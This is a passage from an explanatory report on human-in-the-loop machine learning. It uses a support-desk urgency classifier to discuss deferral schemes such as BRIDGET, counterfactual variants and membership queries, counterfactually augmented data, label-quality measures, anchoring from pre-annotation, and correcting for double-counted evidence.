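| Bayesian, reoffending | 50% | 94% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Similarity, income | 50% | 38% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, reoffending | 50% | 74% | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Mazzoni and colleagues take the 94 per cent acceptance as confirmation that the explanations satisfied these users, but the rise from 52 per cent doesn't show that explanations persuade anyone. The experimenters had programmed the users in the comparison to choose at random, so those users accepted about half of the suggestions. A fairer comparison would have been with users who considered each suggestion without an explanation.

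The rule for accepting also made agreement very likely. In the explanation test, the Bayesian user agreed with Frank on 89 per cent of the income records. Someone who agrees with Frank that often would agree with at least three out of five independent examples about 99 per cent of the time. This agreement shows that the two models are similar, but it is almost no evidence of which is right on the disputed record, where they differ by definition. A person who accepts because the system is usually sensible makes the same mistake.

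Accuracy fell in all four cases, though by only a point or two on the income data. Here too, the drop came with a smaller gap between men and women for the Bayesian user. But a designer who looked only at acceptance would have considered the explanations very successful.

Studies suggest that explanations help when they supply information that the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI system assisted people. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. Explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly any information to the text. A label from March gives the employee new information if they have forgotten it or a colleague assigned it, but a highlighted word in the message on the screen usually doesn't.

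In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for sponsored posts on social media, some with explanations written by ChatGPT. With explanations, they agreed with one another more often and were slightly more accurate on posts that disclosed a sponsor. They also labelled 9 per cent more posts as sponsored. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from annotators favouring the same label, whether or not it was correct. People may also ignore the evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that participants engaged little with the evidence they were shown and did not make significantly better decisions.

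The desk could reduce the pressure to agree by showing the two export messages side by side and asking for both labels again, without marking the system's preference. The employee would then have to compare the messages instead of judging the system. The desk could also include some pairs whose correct labels are already known. Counting how often employees change a correct label to a wrong one in those pairs would show whether the counterexamples inform them or just persuade them to agree.

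### Switching who is in charge

Skeptical learning leaves every decision to the person, even after the classifier has become very good. In learning to defer, the machine makes most decisions and passes on those that a person is better suited to make. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, notes that deferral makes little attempt to let either side learn from the other. BRIDGET, which Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti propose in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024), switches between the two arrangements. The paper reports no experiments with it, so BRIDGET's thresholds are untested.

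The person starts in charge, and BRIDGET issues challenges and offers explanations. The machine can take over if it has processed enough records, its recent accuracy is high enough, and the person agrees. BRIDGET measures accuracy by how often a prediction became the final label, and gives older records less weight so that early errors count less. Suppose a classifier was right on 20 of its first 50 messages and 45 of the next 50. Its unweighted accuracy is 0.65. If each of the first 50 messages has a fifth of the weight of a later one, the weighted accuracy is (0.2 × 20 + 45)/(0.2 × 50 + 50), or 0.82.

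While the machine is in charge, BRIDGET multiplies its confidence in each prediction by this recent accuracy. If the result is below a threshold β, BRIDGET passes the record to the person to decide. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 give 0.72, so with a threshold of 0.75 the person would decide.

Predictions above the threshold, β, can still go to the person as a random check, to guard against relying too much on the machine. BRIDGET draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the prediction only if the number is below β. A threshold of 0.75 therefore means checking 25 per cent of these predictions, and 0.95 means checking 5 per cent. As a result, a desk that raises the threshold to be more careful about doubtful messages will check fewer of the confident ones. Setting the threshold and the rate of random checks separately would avoid this.

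BRIDGET proposes returning control to the person if it has called on them too often or if its recent accuracy drops, since either may mean that the data have changed. The person decides whether to take over. Until then, the classifier learns only from records that the person has labelled. This avoids the loop in which the perfect expert gave way to the system, which then trained on its own predictions.

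The loop can still occur before the machine takes over. When a person accepts a suggestion, BRIDGET counts the machine's prediction as correct and the person's original label as wrong. A tired employee who accepts every suggestion would therefore give the classifier an excellent record, which could qualify the system to take over. The desk should base the handover on messages that an employee labelled without seeing the system's prediction or its counterexamples.

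## What is gained by asking about altered versions of an item?

CINCER's counterexamples are real messages that someone has already labelled, and they can expose conflicts between the desk's existing labels. To make a counterfactual variant, the system or a person copies a real item, alters it slightly, and checks whether the label should change. This can produce a label that the desk might never get from its inbox, because no customer has sent the altered message.

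### Changing one phrase at a time

Suppose an employee labels "Payroll export failed this morning and wages are due today. Thanks, Priya" as urgent. The system changes one phrase at a time and asks the employee to label each variant:

| Change | Employee's label | Classifier's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Urgent | Urgent |
| "failed" becomes "worked" | Routine | Urgent |
| "today" becomes "next month" | Routine | Routine |
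| "this morning" becomes "last night" | Urgent | Urgent |
| "Priya" becomes "Tom" | Urgent | Routine |

The employee's label changes if the export works or if the deadline moves, so both features matter. The classifier has learned to use the deadline but not whether the export worked. It also seems to rely on the sender's name, perhaps because Priya's earlier messages were all urgent. The original message couldn't have revealed either fault, because the classifier already predicted its label correctly.

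Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature that matters. In "Site down, nobody can log in", either half is enough to make the message urgent, so removing only one doesn't change the label. The system would have to change both together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A message with ten phrases has 45 pairs and 1,023 possible sets of one or more phrases to change.

### Asking about items that don't exist

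In learning theory, a question about a variant is a membership query, the companion to the equivalence query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives an example from poker, in which the concept to learn is the set of all pairs of hands where the first beats the second. A learner can choose any two hands, ask whether the first wins, then change one card and ask again.

Such questions can be very efficient. Suppose there are 20 possible features, and a message is urgent only if it has every feature on some unknown list. There are about a million (2²⁰) possible lists. Starting from one urgent message, the learner can find the right list in at most 20 questions by removing each feature in turn and asking whether the message is still urgent. If it isn't, that feature is on the list.

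The learner does need the urgent message, though. Angluin proves that if only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of n features belongs to the concept, a learner that doesn't know which one may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For 20 features, that is over a million.

A learner that can ask only about existing items may need far more questions than one that can construct new items. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap for n items with d numerical features and a flat boundary between two classes. The number of questions is roughly proportional to d log n with constructed items, but can be proportional to n without them. For 10,000 messages with ten features, that means on the order of a hundred questions rather than thousands, ignoring constant factors.

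However, Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof that asking about invented items cannot reduce the number of examples needed for "probably approximately correct" learning, in which the learner only has to do well on most items drawn at random. Unlike invented items, a random sample also shows which kinds of item are common.

These results also assume that the teacher can answer. Baum and Lang first tested query learning on artificial networks, where a program could supply the right answer for any input. In 1992 they tried it on handwritten digits, with people answering. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed. Most arrangements of pixels aren't digits, and the images near the boundary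 between two digits, where the algorithm most needed labels, were the hardest for people to recognise.

Angluin and colleagues responded with a version that lets the teacher answer "I don't know". The finished classifier can then put that item in either class without being counted wrong. They proved that a learner can still find certain kinds of rule in a reasonable time, though the time grows with the number of items the teacher can't label. The support desk should offer its employees the same option, because if none of them can tell whether a garbled variant is urgent, the classifier's prediction for it hardly matters.

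### Readable variants from language models

A program that swaps words at random would fill the desk's queue with messages as hard to make out as those blurs. A language model can write variants that read like real messages, but the variants don't always change the label as intended.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, measured how often this works. They asked language models to edit a text so that a classifier would predict a different label. If the prediction didn't change, their method, iFlip, gave the language model feedback and let it try again. The table shows how often Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, succeeded with a single instruction and with written feedback:

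| Texts | Single instruction | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| News stories, by topic | 42% | 90% |

The successful news variants were less like the originals, with average similarity falling from 0.71 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. This is unsurprising, since turning a sports story into a business story requires changing more than a word or two.

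An altered version counts as a success if it changes the classifier's prediction, even if a person would keep the original label. At the support desk, replacing "Priya" with "Tom" would count as a success because it changes the prediction to "routine". If the system then added the variant to the training data with that label, it would reinforce the classifier's mistake, so a person still has to check the labels.

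### When people write the variants

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers rewrote film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", while others added sarcastic quotation marks or replaced a few adjectives. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers inspected every rewrite and rejected about 2 per cent.

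The rewritten reviews help because they break up misleading associations. "Horror" appeared more often in negative original reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so simple classifiers used both words as evidence. The workers had no reason to change either word, so once each review was paired with its rewrite, "horror" appeared about equally often with both labels and stopped being predictive.

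Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,700 reviews with their rewrites and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews. These are the accuracies for BERT, a pretrained language model:

| Test data | 3,400 ordinary reviews | 1,700 reviews and their rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
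| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The rewrites slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews but raised it on everything else. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are the most useful, because nobody had edited those texts.

But both classifiers in the comparison get the same number of items, and rewriting an item takes much longer than labelling one. In Boecking and colleagues' experiment, people took an average of 24 seconds to label a film review, so a worker could label about 12 reviews in the time it takes to rewrite one. At those speeds, writing 1,700 variants takes about 142 hours, while labelling 19,000 ordinary reviews takes about 127.

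Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on 19,000 ordinary reviews. It reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary reviews and 88.3 per cent on rewritten ones. For roughly the same working time, labelling ordinary reviews therefore led to higher accuracy on ordinary reviews than rewriting did, but lower accuracy on the rewritten ones, which were designed to expose shortcuts. Adding the rewrites to the 19,000 reviews raised accuracy on rewritten reviews to 93.9 per cent without lowering it on ordinary ones. A team that already has plenty of labels may therefore gain more from variants than from more ordinary items.

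### When the system writes and people label

Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, divide the work the other way. Their tool, Mocha, works like this:

1. The user labels some sentences, such as "Breakfast was delicious" as a comment about the product.
2. The system infers a readable rule, for example that sentences containing "good", "delicious" or similar words are about the product.
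3. A language model, GPT-4o, writes variants that still match the rule but that it would give another label. It might write "Breakfast was good but overpriced" as a comment about price.
4. The user accepts or rejects the suggested labels, and the system learns new rules.

The variants are therefore test cases for the current rule. When one participant labelled extracts from tales by emotion, the system learned that any mention of a sister meant "fearful". The participant labelled variants that mentioned a sister but expressed other emotions, and the system eventually switched to words like "frighten". (Some systems achieve a similar effect by turning a person's correction of an explanation into new training items.)

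Eighteen people used the tool for three 25-minute sessions, each with a different version. With the version that showed each variant's unchanged words in grey and changed words in black, participants labelled an average of 85 items per session, compared with about 70 in the other two. That is about 18 seconds per item instead of 21, even though participants were thinking aloud. Workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study took about four minutes to rewrite a single sentence for another task, so labelling a ready-made variant was more than ten times as fast.

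Variants based on the rules were faster to label than other variants only when the changes were highlighted. Participants rated the highlighted version as more useful and felt they learned more about the data, but they didn't find it less mentally demanding.

Adding the labelled variants to the training data raised the average F1 score from 0.52 to 0.72. The score rose for 16 of the 18 participants, fell slightly for one, and fell from 0.92 to 0.78 for another, whose classifier had been by far the best without variants. Part of the gain may come from having more labels to learn from, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't compare these classifiers with ones trained on the same number of ordinary sentences.

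The variants also changed how people labelled the originals. One participant went back to a sentence labelled "service" and added "product", reasoning that for a business such as a doctor's office, the service is the product. Another widened the definition of "service" to include comments about staff. A variant can therefore draw attention to a phrase the annotator had overlooked without suggesting that the first label was wrong.

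But the original can influence the label of the variant. One participant labelled a variant both "sad" and "fearful" because the original had set up a frightening scene, and said that without this context the label would probably have been just "sad". A classifier given only the variant would learn from a label that depends on a sentence missing from its input. The desk could check for this by showing some variants to a second employee without the original.

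### Are variants better than more ordinary items?

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared augmented and unaugmented training sets of equal size. They used another of Kaushik and colleagues' datasets, in which the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

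They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on one of three sets: 1,700 ordinary pairs, the same pairs with 6,600 variants, or 8,300 ordinary pairs. On sentences from other sources, the classifier trained with variants did better than the one trained on 1,700 pairs alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. When a test added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which doesn't change the right answer, the classifier trained with variants did worse than the other two.

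One reason may be that variants repeat most of the original text. The set with variants had only about 70 per cent as many different four-word phrases as the ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues conclude that variants from ordinary crowd work have no obvious value as training data if they take as long to write as new items. They still recommend variants for testing, and cite test sets whose variants took researchers one to three minutes each to write. A support desk has even less reason to write its own training variants, because its customers send it new messages for free.

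*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how variants can do harm. In one example, a photograph's caption mentions two children eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" so that it no longer follows. Every other word now appears once with each label, so a simple classifier gives all of them a weight of zero, including "two". If the next test changes "two" to "three", the classifier won't detect the change.

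In the support desk example, if employees always turn urgent messages into routine ones by changing the deadline, "failed" will appear equally often in both classes. The classifier will then stop using it, as it stopped using "horror" in the film reviews. The method treats any feature that people leave unchanged as irrelevant, even if it is relevant.

Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that variants can be worse than no variants if people edit too few of the features that matter. They also sorted real variants by type of edit, such as inserting words, replacing single words or adding a negation, and trained classifiers on one type at a time. A classifier trained on insertions got 79 per cent of new insertions right but 68 per cent of word replacements, while one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs got 75 per cent of the replacements right. On negations, the two classifiers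 scored 55 and 69 per cent respectively.

A wider mix of edits improved accuracy on sentences from other sources, even with the same number of items. Variants beat ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training items. Beyond that, extra ordinary pairs kept adding new features, while extra variants mostly repeated the same kinds of edit. Variants made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2 per cent against 59.7) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0 per cent. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, so it may already have learned much of what the variants could add.

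The variants also strengthened an existing bias. Sentences with "no" or "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and workers often added such words to create contradictions. This probably explains the poor result in Huang and colleagues' negation test.

Kaushik and colleagues may have avoided these problems with film reviews because a long review gives people many things to change. When two workers rewrote the same review, they both edited only about a quarter of the positions that either one edited. Together, the rewrites therefore covered many ways of expressing an opinion.

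Later work has tried to make machine-written variants more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) let a language model make larger changes than the smallest possible ones. In some settings, models trained on the results classified opinions better than models trained on variants written by people. Wang and colleagues report that iFlip's variants improved accuracy on both ordinary texts and variants written by people, and that better variants improved it more.

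These newer results are encouraging, but they mostly show that variants help when added to existing data, which Huang and colleagues had already found. The support desk has to decide whether employees should label 100 variants or 100 more real messages. If both take about the same time, variants make most sense early on, when the desk has few labels, and for features that never vary in its inbox. The language model should change different things in different messages, and the desk should keep some variants for testing. A classifier that labels both the original and the altered payroll message correctly is less likely to be relying on the sender's name.

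### Drawing an arrow instead of writing an item

Sometimes an annotator knows what would change a label but has no way to produce a new item. Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2024) built an interface for this case in *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations*. It plots labelled items as points on a plane. The annotator selects a point and draws one or more arrows to show the directions in which its label should change. The interface shows the classifier's boundary and test accuracy while training continues, so the annotator can see where to draw the next arrow.

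Suppose the desk plots messages by outage length and the number of customers affected. An employee could draw an arrow from a routine message towards longer outages to indicate that the message would become urgent if the outage went on. The arrow doesn't show how long the outage would have to be.

To learn from it, the system adds a penalty to the usual loss. Let f be the predicted probability that a message is urgent, and let y be 1 for an urgent message and 0 for a routine one. The penalty for an arrow is

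|(2y − 1)s + 1|, where s = tanh(20 × the slope of f along the arrow)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. For a routine message, the penalty is |1 − s|. If the probability of "urgent" rises along the arrow with a slope of 0.1, s is 0.96 and the penalty is 0.04. If the probability falls at the same rate, the penalty is 1.96. The system adjusts the classifier to reduce the average penalty, so that its predictions change in the direction of the arrows.

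Erskine and colleagues demonstrate this with nine artificial points and report no study with users. Arrows are also hard to draw for text, which has far more than two dimensions. For film reviews, the researchers computed each direction from an original review and its rewrite in Kaushik and colleagues' dataset, so someone still had to write each variant.

### The smallest change isn't always the one people prefer

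Systems that generate altered versions of an item usually look for the smallest change that flips the label. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also prefer the smallest change. They showed 20 crowd workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two altered versions that the model would approve. The workers chose the version with the smaller total change in only about 64 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

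The standard measure of closeness divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and adds up the results. In this study, incomes ran from $10,000 to $500,000 and loans from $1,000 to $50,000, so earning $49,000 more and borrowing $4,900 less each count as a change of 0.1, though most applicants would find borrowing less much easier.

The 64 per cent applies only to pairs that the researchers chose because their own estimates of difficulty favoured the more distant version. Those estimates matched the workers' choices only 36 per cent of the time. In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues used 25 choices from each of 41 people to estimate weights for how hard that person found each kind of change. When the participants returned, they preferred the version that was closer by their own weights 80 per cent of the time. Many also had firm limits. One said that an income rise of more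 than 20 per cent was unrealistic because it would mean changing jobs.

The study doesn't show which variants are easiest to label, because these people were choosing changes they would have to make themselves, while an annotator only labels the result. But it is a reason to be wary of judging a variant's quality by how many words were changed. "Payroll export not failed this morning" differs from the original by one word, and "Payroll export is working again" by several, but only the second sounds like something a customer would send.

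## What makes the labels people give more or less accurate?

An employee's label for a message can depend on what else is on the screen, how many messages came before it, and whether the system has already suggested an answer. Researchers studying these effects mostly use three measures of label quality, and a change to the interface can improve one while making another worse.

### Measuring the quality of labels

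The most direct way to measure accuracy is to compare the labels with a reference, such as a specialist's labels or a record of what happened later. The support desk could check its urgent labels against the engineers' log of real outages. But Nahum and colleagues found that references contain errors too. And if a reference has only one label per item, every other answer is counted as a mistake, even one that most people would give, as with the news item about gloomy currency traders.

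Without a reference, two people can label the same items, and the desk can count how often they agree. The raw figure is misleading if one class is much more common than the other. Suppose two employees each call 10 out of 100 messages urgent, and they give 90 of the messages the same label. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

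κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The score is low because the employees agree on only five of the 15 messages that either of them called urgent. Agreement can't reveal mistakes that both people make, for instance because they misread the same instruction.

The third measure is consistency, or how often a person gives an item the same label later. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts repeated their first label for 81.7 per cent of the pages. Consistency doesn't always reflect accuracy, since a person may repeat a mistake the second time or correct it.

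All three measures can count honest differences of opinion as errors. If ten employees split evenly over whether "Any news on this?" is urgent, the desk could store a 0.5 probability of urgent and compare the classifier's prediction with it. But it should first find out whether the employees disagree about the message or about what "urgent" means, because clearer instructions could settle a disagreement about the meaning.

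### What to show with the question

In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) tested what a system should include when it asks for a label. They varied the amount and level of context, whether people saw the system's prediction and its uncertainty, and whether the system asked for further feedback. In one study, people labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were at work. The researchers compared these answers with the strangers' own reports.

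Amershi and colleagues report that, in both studies, people were most accurate when they saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not its uncertainty. The desk can easily apply the finding about context by showing earlier messages in the thread next to "Any news on this?". It should give the classifier those messages too.

The finding about predictions may not apply to active learning. Predictions can help people who would otherwise have to guess, as long as the predictions are usually right, but uncertainty sampling picks the items whose predictions are most likely to be wrong.

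A system can also ask for more detail than people remember. Le, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *A Context-Assisted, Semi-Automated Activity Recall Interface Allowing Uncertainty*, note that people can usually recall the order of their activities but have more trouble with exact start and end times. Their interface suggests labels that people can accept or adjust, and allows for uncertainty. Such an interface would have suited the Trento students, who had to say at 7 pm where they had been at a particular time that morning. If people know only the rough time, the system should let them give a range instead of making them invent a precise answer.

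### Robots that keep asking

The robot experiments mentioned at the start of this report showed that constant questions can annoy people. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, also measured what the robot learned and whether people answered its questions. Each of 24 people taught the robot four arrangements of paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. The robot asked no questions in one session and asked one after every label in another. In a third, it asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing or when few useful examples remained. In the fourth, it waited for the teacher to ask whether it had any questions.

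When the robot asked no questions, only six people taught it the exact definition. People also tended to overestimate how much it had learned, which could lead a teacher to stop too early. All three ways of asking questions produced better results, with no significant difference between them. But when the robot asked questions, people underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it had learned the definition, so the questions did not save a significant amount of time.

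People felt least in control when the robot asked questions constantly, though some found this the easiest way to teach, one of them "because I didn't have to think". People also answered a larger share of the constant questions than of the occasional ones. This surprised Cakmak and colleagues, who suggest that more of the occasional questions were uninformative and that teachers who had begun by directing the lesson may have been reluctant to give up control.

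Everyone did the session without questions first, and each way of asking always came with the same arrangement of shapes. Some of the improvement over that session may therefore come from practice or from easier definitions.

Between the last two ways of asking, two thirds of the teachers preferred inviting the questions and the rest preferred letting the robot decide. An interactive system could therefore start by asking only when invited and let people switch to automatic questions. Either way, it should avoid questions whose answers it can already predict, since people noticed these and often ignored them.

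The order of the questions may affect accuracy too. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that choosing questions only for their value to the learner can slow people down or cause more errors. They had 26 people teach a robot that chose questions by uncertainty sampling, by how they followed on from one another, or by a mixture of the two. The mixture was a good compromise between the robot's learning and people's effort. The support desk could select messages by uncertainty but group them by subject, so that an employee doesn't have to switch between billing and outages after every message.

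Even a well-chosen question can get a careless answer. In *How Much Should a Robot Trust the User Feedback?*, a study with 24 people, some users gave simplistic answers that made a robot worse at recognising poses. Giving their answers less weight preserved the benefits of active learning. The desk could also give less weight to labels given quickly, but it should first check that they are less accurate, because people also answer quickly when a message is easy to label.

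### Seeing the machine's answer first

To save time, a program can fill in labels for people to correct, a method called pre-annotation. It was already in use in the early 1990s for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels. Its creators found that labelling words by hand took about twice as long as correcting automatic labels, led to about twice as much disagreement and had an error rate about 50 per cent higher.

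If people sometimes accept a system's suggested labels without checking them, their labels can become less accurate even as they agree with each other more often. Suppose two employees each label 90 per cent of a set of doubtful messages correctly when working alone. With two classes and independent errors, they agree on 82 per cent. Now the system shows them a prediction that is right 70 per cent of the time, and each accepts it without reading the message in 80 per cent of cases. Their accuracy drops to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 74 per cent. But their overall agreement rises to 88 per cent, because they both accept the prediction, and therefore agree, on 64 per cent of the messages. They also finish sooner, so their employer might think the suggestions had helped.

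In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of showing people a model's predictions and explanations during active learning. Three groups of 12 crowd workers judged from census profiles whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the model's predictions, and the third also saw the predictions with charts of the features that had most influenced each one. Each worker labelled 20 profiles chosen by a new model and 20 chosen by a model that had already learned from about 200 labels.

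| What workers saw | Agreed with new model | Correct labels, new model | Agreed with trained model | Correct labels, trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile only | 55.0% | 66.7% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Agreement with the model rose at each step, but accuracy did not. Each figure is based on only 240 labels, so differences of a few percentage points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The models also improved by about the same amount in all three groups.

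The averages combine two opposite effects. Workers who had done well on practice questions gave better labels when they saw explanations than when they saw only the prediction. With explanations, those who had done badly gave worse labels and were more likely to agree with wrong predictions. The groups were small, but the result suggests showing explanations only to people who know the subject well enough to reject a bad one. At the desk, an explanation of why the classifier marked an outage report as urgent might help an engineer, while a trainee might simply accept it.

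Suggestions from language models have similar effects. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators tended to adopt the suggestions and became more confident but no faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels to test language models, the models' measured performance rose. Test sets should therefore exclude labels from people who saw a model's suggestions, because otherwise the test partly measures how persuasive the suggestions were.

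The same problem affects audits of a model's work. If reviewers can see the model's answers, their agreement with the model is weaker evidence of accuracy than matching answers from people who can't see them.

The simplest precaution is to ask for the person's label before showing the machine's, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. The person can then reconsider if the two differ, and the desk can keep both answers. This gives up most of the time that pre-annotation might save. If the desk can't spare that time, it could hide the suggestions for a random tenth of the messages and have a specialist check a sample from both groups. If accuracy is lower where employees saw suggestions, the suggestions are saving time but making the labels less accurate.

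### When the annotator's idea of a class changes

People often begin with only a rough idea of a class and refine it as they see more items. Kulesza and colleagues call this concept evolution. An employee sorting customer complaints might label the first few threats to cancel as routine, then decide after 200 messages that they should be urgent. Both decisions may be reasonable, but the classifier now has conflicting labels for the same kind of message. *Machine Teaching* (2017) warns that such inconsistencies can be harmful.

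Consistency alone doesn't distinguish a changed definition from carelessness. Suppose an employee labels 200 messages again and changes 36 labels, which is about as inconsistent as the experts with the web pages. If the changes are slips, roughly as many should go from routine to urgent as the other way. If the employee has widened the definition of "urgent", most of them will go from routine to urgent. A test of symmetry measures the imbalance. With two classes, it is

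(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. An even split of 18 and 18 gives 0. A split of 28 and 8 gives 11.1, well above the 3.84 at which statisticians usually reject chance as an explanation. By a test of this kind, six of the nine experts had significantly changed how they labelled the pages.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into groups within each class and tag the groups. The employee could put the complaints about cancelling in a separate group under "routine". If the definition changes, the employee can reconsider that group instead of searching through 200 messages. Across five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, people whose ideas were changing labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with the ordinary method. Structured labelling doesn't show which definition is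 right, so someone still has to decide whether those complaints are urgent.

Annotators can define the same label differently from the start. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that writing complete instructions is often impractical, even for seemingly simple classes. Annotators then fill the gaps in different ways. Screening out people who disagree with the majority doesn't solve this and can reject honest work. The desk should instead look for groups of similar messages on which employees disagree, settle the definition, and correct the old labels in those groups.

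### Counting the same evidence twice

An employee who has seen statistics from the training data may repeat them back to the system as if they were independent knowledge. For example, a screen might show that "upgrade" appears mostly in spam, which is true of the first 100 labelled messages but not of later ones. If the employee then tells the system that "upgrade" is a good sign of spam, and the system treats this as new evidence, it counts the same 100 messages twice and becomes too sure of an accidental pattern.

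Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, developed a correction. Their model predicted star ratings for kitchen products from the words in reviews. It learned from only 500 reviews but considered 824 words and phrases, so it could easily pick up accidental patterns. Participants used sliders to estimate the probability that each of 70 words or phrases was relevant to the rating. The sliders started at the model's own estimates for one group and at 0 for the other.

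The correction assumes that people combine the estimate they see with their own knowledge by Bayes' rule. If p is the probability on the screen and q is the person's answer, the person's own knowledge multiplied the odds by

[q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

For the phrase "buy this", the model estimated a probability of 0.70, and people who saw that estimate answered 0.77 on average. Their answers raised the odds from 2.33 to 3.35, a factor of 1.43, which would move even odds to a probability of only 0.59. If the system treated 0.77 as independent evidence, it would multiply 2.33 by 3.35 and arrive at 0.89. The corrected calculation multiplies 2.33 by 1.43 instead and arrives at 0.77. Without the correction, a person who just agreed with 0.70 would raise the estimate to 0.84 despite adding no knowledge.

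The table shows the average squared error in predicted ratings for 4,649 other reviews. Daee and colleagues analysed answers from 45 people.

| Feedback used | Error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.835 |
| From people who did not see the model's estimates | 1.749 |
| From people who saw them, without correction | 1.744 |
| From people who saw them, with correction | 1.705 |

The correction reduced the error for each of the 22 people who had seen the estimates. Without it, showing the estimates made almost no difference.

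The correction may also remove some real knowledge. People who hadn't seen the model's estimates still gave answers that correlated with them at 0.33, presumably because both the answers and the estimates were partly based on good evidence about which words were relevant. A perfect correction would preserve that correlation, but this one reduced it to about zero in the group that had seen the estimates.

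Assuming that people follow Bayes' rule also gives odd results for extreme estimates. The model gave "disappointed" a probability of 0.99, and people who saw this answered 0.96 on average. Under the formula, that answer counts as evidence that the word is irrelevant, although people may not have bothered to move the slider all the way. This does little harm here, because the corrected estimate is still 0.96.

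A system should record with each answer what the person had already seen, or ask before showing any statistics. Similarly, once an employee has written rules to fix the classifier's mistakes on a set of test messages, the desk needs new test messages.

### Correcting mistakes and trusting the system

People who correct a system's mistakes may come to think it is worse than it is. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs with boxes drawn around faces, supposedly by an AI system. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made them wrong in 18 of the photographs. All participants said whether the boxes in each photograph were right, but only one group also corrected them. The researchers told that group that the system would learn from the corrections between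 rounds.

The people who made corrections trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds, fell from 90 to 70, or stayed at 80. The effects were fairly small. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting mistakes takes more effort than confirming right answers, which makes the mistakes easier to remember.

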